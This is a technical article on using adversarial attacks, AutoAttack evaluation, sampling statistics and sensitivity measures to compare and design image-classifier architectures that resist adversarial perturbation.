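# Using tests and robustness measurements to design neural networks that resist adversarial perturbation

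## What is tested, what is designed, and how the two connect

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make them mislabel a picture they would otherwise label correctly. A change chosen to cause such an error is called an adversarial perturbation. Most work on resisting these perturbations concerns training, in which a network learns from examples. A smaller body of work concerns the architecture, the fixed plan of the network. In this work, engineers attack or otherwise test a trained network, change its architecture based on the results, then train and test the new network.

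### The network and its plan

A neural network is a chain of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function called the activation. The most common activation, ReLU, returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training starts from random weights and measures the error on labelled images with a loss function, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Before training, the designer chooses the architecture, which includes the number and size of the layers, their activation and how they connect.

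Image networks rely on convolutional layers. Such a layer slides a small filter, typically 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and records the response at every position. Each filter produces one map of responses, called a channel, and the number of channels is the layer's width. Long chains of these layers were hard to train until He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the residual block. A block with input $x$ returns

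$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where $F$ is a short run of two or three layers and the added $x$ travels along a shortcut around them. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, a 34-layer network without shortcuts made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With shortcuts the deeper network came out ahead, at 25.0% against 27.9%.

Much of the robustness literature uses a wider variant of the residual network that Zagoruyko and Komodakis described in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). Their networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, begin with one convolution, followed by three stages of residual blocks. The stages work at resolutions of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels and have $16k$, $32k$ and $64k$ channels, where $k$ is the widening factor. WRN-28-10, for example, has 28 convolutional layers and $k = 10$, so its stages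 have 160, 320 and 640 channels. The number of weights grows in proportion to the number of blocks and to the square of $k$. At 40 layers, doubling $k$ from 4 to 8 increases the number of weights from 8.9 million to 35.7 million.

Authors define "depth" differently. Zagoruyko and Komodakis count convolutional layers. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, count the blocks in each stage, and *Minimum Block Width for Universal Approximation by Residual Neural Networks* (2026) counts the total number of residual blocks. A WRN-34-10 has three stages of five blocks, with two convolutions per block, plus four convolutions outside the blocks. Its depth is therefore 34 by the first definition, 5 per stage by the second, and 15 by the third.

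### How small changes add up

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the network gives to image $x$, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\delta$ for a perturbation. The $\ell_\infty$ norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change that $\delta$ makes to any single pixel value. The network is locally robust at $x$, with perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, if

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

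*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same definition of local robustness for other ways of measuring distance. The usual perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Local robustness does not require the label to be right, so a network that labels every image "cat" is locally robust everywhere. Robust accuracy, the usual score, therefore counts only test images that the network labels correctly both before and after an attack.

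*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, to explain why such a small budget can be enough. To raise the score, an attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every input with a negative one. Each change raises the score by $\varepsilon |w_i|$, so with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With 100 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each input adds only 0.005, but the total is 0.5. If the classifier answers "cat" for positive scores and an image starts at 0.4, the same attack in the opposite direction lowers the score to −0.1 and changes the label. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so the same weights and budget would move its score by more than 15.

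Random noise of the same size has far less effect than an attack. If each of the 100 inputs moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.05, a tenth of what the attacker achieves. For the same reason, training on random noise gives a network little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, adding random noise of the full permitted size to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

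A deep network is not linear, so this arithmetic only motivates an attack on one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks are nearly linear by counting the linear pieces in a network's output as the input moves along a line. The count was significantly higher along the direction of attack than along random directions. This is evidence against near-linearity as the full explanation of why networks are vulnerable, though attacks based on that idea work well.

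### Attacks, and training against them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also due to Goodfellow and colleagues, replaces the weights of the linear score with the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If $L(\theta, x, y)$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$, the attacked image is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

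One gradient computation shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and the attack moves every pixel in that direction by the maximum allowed amount. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the attacker must then clip the result to the valid pixel range, since a pixel cannot be brighter than white.

FGSM trusts a gradient taken at the original image across the whole distance $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh at each point it reaches:

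$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel pushed the same way each time reaches the limit in four steps. Further steps can still strengthen the attack, because the gradient at a pixel may change sign as other pixels change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tests one CIFAR-10 network against both attacks at a budget of 8/255. The network's clean accuracy, on unmodified images, was 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the name of the attack, and final figures now usually come from AutoAttack,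 a standard set of four attacks.

That network owed its resistance to adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is to find the worst perturbation of each training image, which PGD does approximately. The outer part is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed copies. With seven PGD steps, each update requires seven extra gradient computations, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as standard training on unmodified images.

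Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, a network trained only on FGSM images fits the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD. They also found that small networks trained against PGD on the digits gave the same answer to every image, although the same networks learned to classify well under standard training. Separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves, and the small networks could not represent one.

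### The design loop

If a network's architecture limits how robust it can become, an engineer can try to improve the architecture. The engineer trains a network, measures its robust accuracy, changes the architecture, then trains the new network from scratch and measures again under the same attack. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this with variants of WRN-34-10. They gave each of the three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, adversarially trained all 125 combinations and attacked each one with 20 steps of PGD. Among networks with around 20 million weights, robust accuracy differed by about six percentage points depending on where the blocks were.

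The field has borrowed terms from software engineering, such as test suite and coverage (a score for how much of a network's internal behaviour a set of tests has exercised), but networks are repaired differently from programs. When a program fails a test, a programmer can often trace the failure to a line of code and correct it without changing the other lines. A network has no such line to correct because, as Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, it lacks explicit control logic, and its decisions are implicit in its layers and a very large number of weights. Developers therefore improve a network by retraining it with the test inputs, as Dong, Liu and colleagues put it, rather than by fixing the bugs that the tests reveal, as they would in a program.

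Retraining can change every weight, so the network's answers may also change on images that had nothing to do with the failure. If the engineer changes the architecture, the old weights may not even fit the new layers, and training normally starts again from random values. The new network may fail tests that its predecessor passed, so the engineer has to run all of them again. Each test score belongs to one trained network and reflects the training method and the random starting weights as well as the architecture.

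### Searching for an architecture automatically

An engineer can hand the loop to an algorithm. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, state the task as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\mathrm{val}}\big(w^*(a), a\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\mathrm{train}}(w, a).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, the set of architectures the algorithm can choose from, and $w^*(a)$ are the weights that training gives to architecture $a$. The algorithm looks for the architecture with the lowest loss on validation images, which are not used to fit those weights. To search for robustness, an engineer replaces the validation loss with the loss under attack, or with a proxy that takes less compute to evaluate.

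One family of methods works by sampling candidates. The algorithm trains each candidate at least partly, records its score and uses the scores so far to pick the next. An evolutionary search, for instance, makes small random changes to the best candidates found. Sampling puts few restrictions on the score, but every sample requires a training run. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cites two earlier searches that took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day).

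DARTS is differentiable and took a few GPU days. It treats part of the network as a graph in which each edge carries one operation, such as a convolution. During the search, every edge carries all the candidate operations and outputs their weighted average. The mixing weights come from adjustable numbers $\alpha_o$, one per operation, through the softmax function $e^{\alpha_o} / \sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}$. With five operations and equal $\alpha$ values, each has a share of 0.2; raising one value by 2 lifts its share to about 0.65. Because the shares vary smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them. The search alternates between a step on the $\alpha$ values, which lowers the validation loss, and a step on the ordinary weights, which lowers the training loss. At the end, it keeps the strongest operations, discards the weights and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search is fast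 because all candidates share a single set of weights, but an operation that does well in the mixture may do badly in the final network.

### The NAS-Bench-201 space

Search methods are hard to compare when each uses its own search space and training settings. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) therefore defines a search space small enough to train every network in it. All the networks have the same skeleton: an opening convolution, three stages of five cells each, with 16, 32 and 64 channels respectively, a residual block between stages to halve the resolution, and a final classifying layer. The networks differ only in the design of the cell, which is the same for all fifteen cells in a network.

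A cell has four nodes in a fixed order, with an edge from each node to every later one, for a total of six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution, 3-by-3 average pooling (which replaces each value with the mean of its neighbourhood), a skip that passes the input on unchanged, or a "zero" that removes the edge. Each node adds up the outputs of its incoming edges. Five choices on each of six edges give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ designs.

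Many of these are the same network written differently. For example, a cell whose only operation is a convolution from the first node to the last computes the same function as a cell with a skip connection from the first node to the second and the same convolution from the second to the last. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, count 6,466 distinct designs after removing such duplicates.

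Dong and Yang trained every design with the same recipe, for 200 passes through the data, and published the results, so anyone can look up a design's accuracy without training it. The results can also be used to identify search methods that fail. DARTS settled on a cell made up entirely of skips, with a clean accuracy of 54.3% on CIFAR-10, while picking designs at random and keeping the best reached 93.7% on average. Dong and Yang suggest that DARTS may have failed because its settings were tuned for a different space. The space provides limited evidence about robustness. Every design has the same number of cells per stage and the same number of channels, so researchers can use the space to compare operations and wiring but not ways to distribute depth and width. The original networks also had only standard training.

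### Two questions about the loop

Early evidence suggests that architecture affects robustness under both standard and adversarial training. Jung and colleagues attacked all 6,466 distinct designs in one search space and found that networks with the same number of weights ranged from 20% to 41% in mean robust accuracy. Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained and tested more than 1,200 residual networks, and concluded that architectural components can matter as much as the choice of adversarial training method.

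Even when candidates vary widely in robustness, the loop is useful only if the engineer can tell the more robust ones from the less robust ones. The test must take little enough computation to run on many candidates, and its errors must be smaller than the differences between them. The ranking must also hold after the training that the final network will receive. A cell that ranks first after standard training may have no advantage once every candidate has been adversarially trained.

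## Measuring robust accuracy well enough to compare designs

To compare two designs by robust accuracy, an engineer specifies what the attacker may do, chooses an attack, decides which test images to count, repeats the training with several random seeds, and then compares the scores. The choice of attack matters most. A weak attack can overstate a network's robust accuracy by 30 percentage points or more, while chance variation from the test images and random seed usually changes the score by about a point.

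### Fixing the threat model

A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Evaluations usually limit the changes with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and most also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and the weights. Few real attackers know that much, but if a network resists only attackers who know less, its score may depend on keeping the architecture or weights secret.

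All candidates need the same budget, in training as well as in testing, because robustness at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at another. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) adversarially trained a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing, once with a budget of 0.1 and once with 0.2. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, the two networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%, a gap of about two points. With a budget of 0.2, they scored 8.35% and 68.24%, a gap of about 60 points.

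Scores from different threat models are not comparable. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan), for example, measures distance with the Euclidean norm and draws random points at a fixed distance from each image. This method finds many failures without access to the network's weights, but a network that passes random tests may still fail when the direction of the perturbation is chosen to cause an error.

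### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the network on more images. Certified accuracy, which rests on proofs, gives a lower bound. PGD often gives a loose upper bound. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute this to PGD's loss function and fixed step size.

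With a fixed step size, the loss on the attacked image stops rising after a few steps. The best step size also differs between networks, so an engineer who uses one setting for every candidate attacks some harder than others.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose a network's three highest class scores are 5, 4 and 1, with the correct class first. The softmax function turns them into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the loss has a useful gradient. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the label the network gives to any image, so its true robustness stays the same. But the probability of the second class is now about $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

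Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. It runs for 100 steps.
- Targeted Auto-PGD uses a different loss and tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
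- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine target classes. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and it may query the network 5,000 times per image.

The new loss in targeted Auto-PGD builds on the difference of logits ratio, or DLR (logits are the class scores before softmax). In its untargeted form,

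$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 4 and 1 it equals −1/4. For 5,000, 4,000 and 1,000 it is still −1/4, so rescaling the network no longer hides the gradient.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The combined robust accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks that had no random component. In 48 cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 of those the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

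Fixed settings also make scores from different laboratories comparable, and *AutoAttack* has remained a common benchmark, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes. Other attacks may still lower a given network's accuracy further. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each defence's AutoAttack score next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

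### Cheaper attacks inside the loop

AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and another 5,000 queries to test an image that resists all its attacks, far more than 20-step PGD or single-step FGSM. A design loop may score hundreds of candidates, often many times each during training, so engineers use FGSM or PGD in the loop and run AutoAttack only on the final shortlist.

Pan and Yao (2026) follow this division of labour in *FastAT Benchmark*, which compares 21 adversarial training methods on one architecture, ResNet-18. They set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and measured accuracy on them under ten-step PGD during training. For each run, they kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy on these images, then attacked it with AutoAttack on the test images.

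Their results also show how misleading a score that takes less compute can be. Under 50 steps of PGD, networks trained with a single-step method called SSAT scored 51.46%, while those from ordinary PGD training scored 46.31%. The order reversed under AutoAttack, where the SSAT networks scored 38.33% and the PGD-trained ones 44.33%. More PGD steps would not have revealed the problem, since SSAT's score fell by less than one point between 10 steps and 50.

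These networks differed in training method, not in architecture. When every candidate has the same training, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack may vary less, but an engineer should check this by running AutoAttack on a few candidates from the top, middle and bottom of the PGD ranking. If the two attacks rank these candidates differently, the loop needs a stronger inner attack or a longer list of finalists.

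### Catastrophic overfitting

Attacks that need little compute cause a different problem when they are also used to generate training images. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained WRN-28-10 networks on FGSM images, with three random seeds per budget. At a budget of 4/255, the networks averaged 87.86% clean accuracy and 61.58% under AutoAttack. At 8/255, their clean accuracy was still 84.89%, but their AutoAttack accuracy was 0.00%. Three other fast training methods had lower clean accuracy at that budget, between 74.73% and 80.14%, but robust accuracies of 36% to 42%. Choosing by clean accuracy at 8/255 would therefore have favoured FGSM training, the least robust of the four methods.

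Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, and Mądry and colleagues had already seen it at larger budgets. The network trains only on the images FGSM produces in a single step. It can lower its training loss by becoming robust throughout the neighbourhood of each image. It can also do so by distorting its loss surface so that FGSM's step lands on a point the network classifies correctly, even though it still misclassifies other points within the budget. In the second case, the FGSM score stays high, but PGD finds the remaining errors.

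Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, tracked "abnormal adversarial examples", attacked training images that fail to mislead the network. The process reinforces itself because training on these images distorts the decision boundary further, and the distorted boundary produces more of them. Suppressing them prevented the collapse.

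Mehouachi and Jabari connect the collapse to how the gradient spreads over the pixels. Because FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, the angle $\theta$ between the gradient $g$ and the FGSM step satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2},$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient values, $\|g\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the gradient and $n$ is the number of inputs. If all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image have gradients of equal size, the cosine is 1 and the two directions agree. If 30 inputs share nearly all of the gradient equally, the cosine is about 0.1 and the angle is 84 degrees. Most of the FGSM step then goes into pixels whose gradient is close to zero, where a straight-line estimate says little about the effect of a large move. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Mehouachi and Jabari, the gradient became sharply more concentrated just as robustness collapsed.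 Their remedy, which softens the FGSM step when the gradient is concentrated, avoided the collapse at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, though one setting still failed late in training on CIFAR-100.

The collapse can come suddenly. In one run that Mehouachi and Jabari describe, accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 47% to 16% at the 37th pass through the data. A design loop that trains its candidates with FGSM to save time should therefore run PGD on held-out images after every pass. If the loop also scores candidates with FGSM, a collapsed one can look like the best.

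### Gradient masking and the k-winners-take-all activation

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are of little use to an attacker, but adversarial images still exist within the budget. The rescaled scores described above are a simple example. Masking matters for architecture because a designer can introduce it, deliberately or by accident, with a new activation or layer.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) did it deliberately in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They replaced ReLU with an activation that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a layer's outputs are 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10 and $k = 2$, the activation passes on 0.90, 0.51, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.52, the activation passes on 0.90, 0, 0.52 and 0 instead. The next layer receives a very different input, and the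 network's scores change abruptly.

Xiao and colleagues showed that in a wide layer such jumps lie close together, so almost any small perturbation crosses one. A gradient describes the network only up to the next jump, so it soon stops being useful to an attacker. They wanted the network's adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated". The jumps are much sparser when the weights change and the image stays fixed, which is why ordinary training still works. In their tests, networks with this activation did better than ReLU networks under every white-box attack they tried, with and without adversarial training.

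Stronger attacks found those examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined this defence, k-winners-take-all, and twelve others from leading conferences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), their attack on k-winners-take-all used 400 steps of PGD and estimated the gradient by averaging. Averaging helps because the jumps at nearby points partly cancel, which leaves the overall slope. *Beware the Black-Box* also points out that the original tests included white-box attacks and a weak attack that transferred images from another network, but no attacker who could query the defended network itself.

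Croce and Hein's scores for the released k-winners-take-all network show the masking clearly. The table compares them with scores for two other CIFAR-10 networks, the adversarially trained WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues and a ResNet-18 from Atzmon and colleagues (2019). The budget is 8/255 for the first network and 0.031, almost the same, for the others.

| Accuracy (%) | Mądry and colleagues | Atzmon and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
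|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.14 | 81.30 | 79.28 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 79.67 | 39.99 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28 | 41.16 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 40.73 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 47.99 | 20.44 |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 44.04 | 40.22 | 18.50 |
| Originally published | 47.04 | 43.17 | 52.4 |

On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB fails on every image, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, finds most of the adversarial examples. AutoAttack's accuracy estimate for this network was still too high. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack alone lowered the accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

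For the same reason, Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can replace an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence. Nearly all of the thirteen defences had come with some adaptive evaluation, but it had not been enough. Changing a network's depth or width gives an evaluator little new to target, so AutoAttack is a reasonable final test for such a change. A change that introduces jumps, randomness or rounding also needs an attack designed for it. One common method runs the network unchanged but replaces the new component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

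### Warning signs

Several patterns suggest that a measured robust accuracy is too high, and an engineer can check for all of them by comparing attacks they can already run.

- A gradient-free attack does much better than gradient-based ones. The size of the gap matters, because on handwritten digits Square Attack was at least as strong as the other three attacks on all nine networks that Croce and Hein tested. For the digit network of Mądry and colleagues its lead was only two points.
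- Changing the loss function changes the score by tens of points. The network of Atzmon and colleagues appears to lose almost nothing under cross-entropy and loses half its accuracy under DLR.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or restarts, which means that the attack has not converged.
- PGD works best with an extremely large step. Croce and Hein saw this mainly on networks that probably mask their gradients, where such a step turns PGD into something closer to a random search.
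- Accuracy under FGSM is far above accuracy under PGD. After FGSM training, this points to catastrophic overfitting.
- The network appears to survive an impossible budget. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, to which the network can give only one label. No CIFAR-10 classifier can then score above 10%, so a higher figure means that the attack has failed.

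Smooth behaviour during the attack is not a reliable sign of robustness. Durgule recorded the loss at every PGD step, with a budget of 0.1, for the two adversarially trained clothing networks. Their average final losses were close (0.388 and 0.440), but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 60 points apart. The network that did worse at 0.2 had the steadier gradient direction from step to step.

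### Which images to count

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly under attack. Some authors instead consider only the images that the network labels correctly before the attack, and report the share that it still labels correctly under attack. Downing and Bultan, for instance, define robustness only around correctly classified inputs. Attack success rate is usually also a share of the initially correct images, in which case it equals one minus the share still labeled correctly.

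If $A$ is clean accuracy, $R$ is robust accuracy over all images and $S$ is the surviving share of the correctly labelled ones, then

$$R = A \times S \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = \frac{R}{A}.$$

Durgule's network trained at a budget of 0.1 has a clean accuracy of 86.02% and a robust accuracy of 72.98% at that budget. Its surviving share is 0.7298 / 0.8602, or 84.8%. Mistaking that figure for robust accuracy would overstate it by almost 12 points. The conversion works only if $A$ and $R$ come from the same images, so an engineer who attacks 1,000 test images needs the clean accuracy on those 1,000.

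The choice of denominator can also change which design appears better, because the surviving share is higher when a network already gets difficult images wrong before the attack. In Pan and Yao's results, ordinary PGD training and a faster method called Free-AT have nearly identical AutoAttack accuracies of 44.33% and 44.34%. Their clean accuracies are 85.35% and 75.20%, so their surviving shares are about 52% and 59%. Free-AT therefore leads by seven points on surviving share, although its accuracy is almost the same under attack and ten points lower without one. Robust accuracy over all images, reported beside clean accuracy, is the safer figure for comparing designs.

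### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a network might meet. If a network has robust accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about one point either way. Evaluators often attack fewer images to save time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points when accuracy is near 50%.

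For two networks tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points. Candidates in a design loop face the same images, however, and many images are easy or hard for both. Only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If $b$ images survive only on the first network and $c$ only on the second, the difference in robust accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error

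$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Suppose that on 1,000 of the 10,000 images, only one of the two networks is correct. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about $\sqrt{1000}/10000$, or 0.32 points. If the first network is correct on 540 of those images and the second on 460, the first leads by 0.8 points, or 2.5 standard errors. If the engineer treated the results as two separate samples, the same lead would be only 1.1 standard errors and would look like chance. The paired calculation needs the result for each image, so the engineer should save those as well as the final percentages.

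### Variation between training runs

The paired calculation compares two trained networks, but the designer wants to compare two architectures. Retraining the same architecture with a different random seed changes the starting weights, the order of images and the score. Pan and Yao trained every method with three seeds. The standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 0.5 points for 15 of the 21 methods, 0.08 for ordinary PGD training, and 25.27 for ELLE, an unstable method.

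Averaging robust accuracy over seeds can hide a run that collapsed. The run that Mehouachi and Jabari saw fail at the 37th pass was one of three. The version they kept from just before the collapse scored 39.21% under AutoAttack, while the other two runs averaged 49.34%. The average of all three, 45.96%, does not represent any single run. With so few runs, an engineer should report each run's score.

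Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread in scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six times it. A loop that tests many similar architectures under one training method can estimate the spread better by pooling the variation within each architecture, provided none of them is unstable.

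Sampling error and seed variation answer different questions. In Pan and Yao's results, PGD training with averaged weights scores 50.49%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over three seeds, and a single-step method called NuAT scores 50.10%, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The standard error of the difference from seeds alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2 + 0.18^2}{3}} \approx 0.14,$$

so the lead of 0.39 points is nearly three standard errors and would probably reappear if someone retrained both and tested them on the same images. Whether it would hold on new images is less clear. If typical networks from the two methods disagree on 1,000 test images, sampling adds an error of up to 0.32 points, and the lead shrinks to little more than one standard error.

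By this standard, the differences of about six points that Huang, Wang and colleagues found between networks of similar size are far too large to be noise. A half-point gain from a single run is not convincing. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3 points, three runs of each design reduce the standard error due to seeds in the difference to about 0.24 points, so even then a half-point gain is only about two standard errors.

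Picking the best of many candidates also introduces bias. If 100 networks are equally robust and any two differ on 100 of 1,000 validation images, chance alone moves each network's score by about 0.7 points relative to the others. The highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 times that far above the mean, so the winner appears almost two points better than average even though it is no more robust than the rest. Testing the finalists again on images that weren't used in the selection removes this bias.

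## Sensitivity measures that stand in for attacks

An engineer has to train a candidate network and then attack it to measure its robust accuracy, and a search may involve hundreds of candidates. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, call the amount of computation prohibitive. Many designers therefore use a sensitivity measure, a number that estimates robustness from a network's gradients, weights or internal features. Some of these measures need only a few gradient computations, and some work on an untrained network. Many are also smooth functions of the mixing weights in a DARTS-style search, so gradient descent can improve them directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Enhancement of Neural Networks via Architecture Search with Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, give another reason to use sensitivity measures: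 they do not depend on any particular attack, whereas a design chosen because it resists one attack may fail against another.

### The input-output Jacobian

The Jacobian $J(x)$ of a network lists how fast each class score changes with each input value. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows, one per class, and 3,072 columns. If the scores $z_k$ are nearly linear around an image $x$, and no input value can move by more than $\varepsilon$, then

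$$|z_k(x+\delta) - z_k(x)| \;\approx\; |J_k(x)\cdot\delta| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|J_k(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\|J_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in row $k$. This is the earlier argument about linear scores, with derivatives in place of weights. Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, average the right-hand side over classes and images and call the result the Jacobian norm bound.

Another common choice is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A program can estimate it without computing every row by taking the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the class scores. The squared length of this gradient is, on average, proportional to the squared norm.

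Both versions assume that the slope at the clean image holds across the whole perturbation budget. A network with discontinuities in its output, such as one with the k-winners-take-all activation, can have a small Jacobian at an image, yet its prediction can still change a short distance away.

### The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian

The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and so describes how quickly the slope itself changes. Near an image where the loss has gradient $g$,

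$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta .$$

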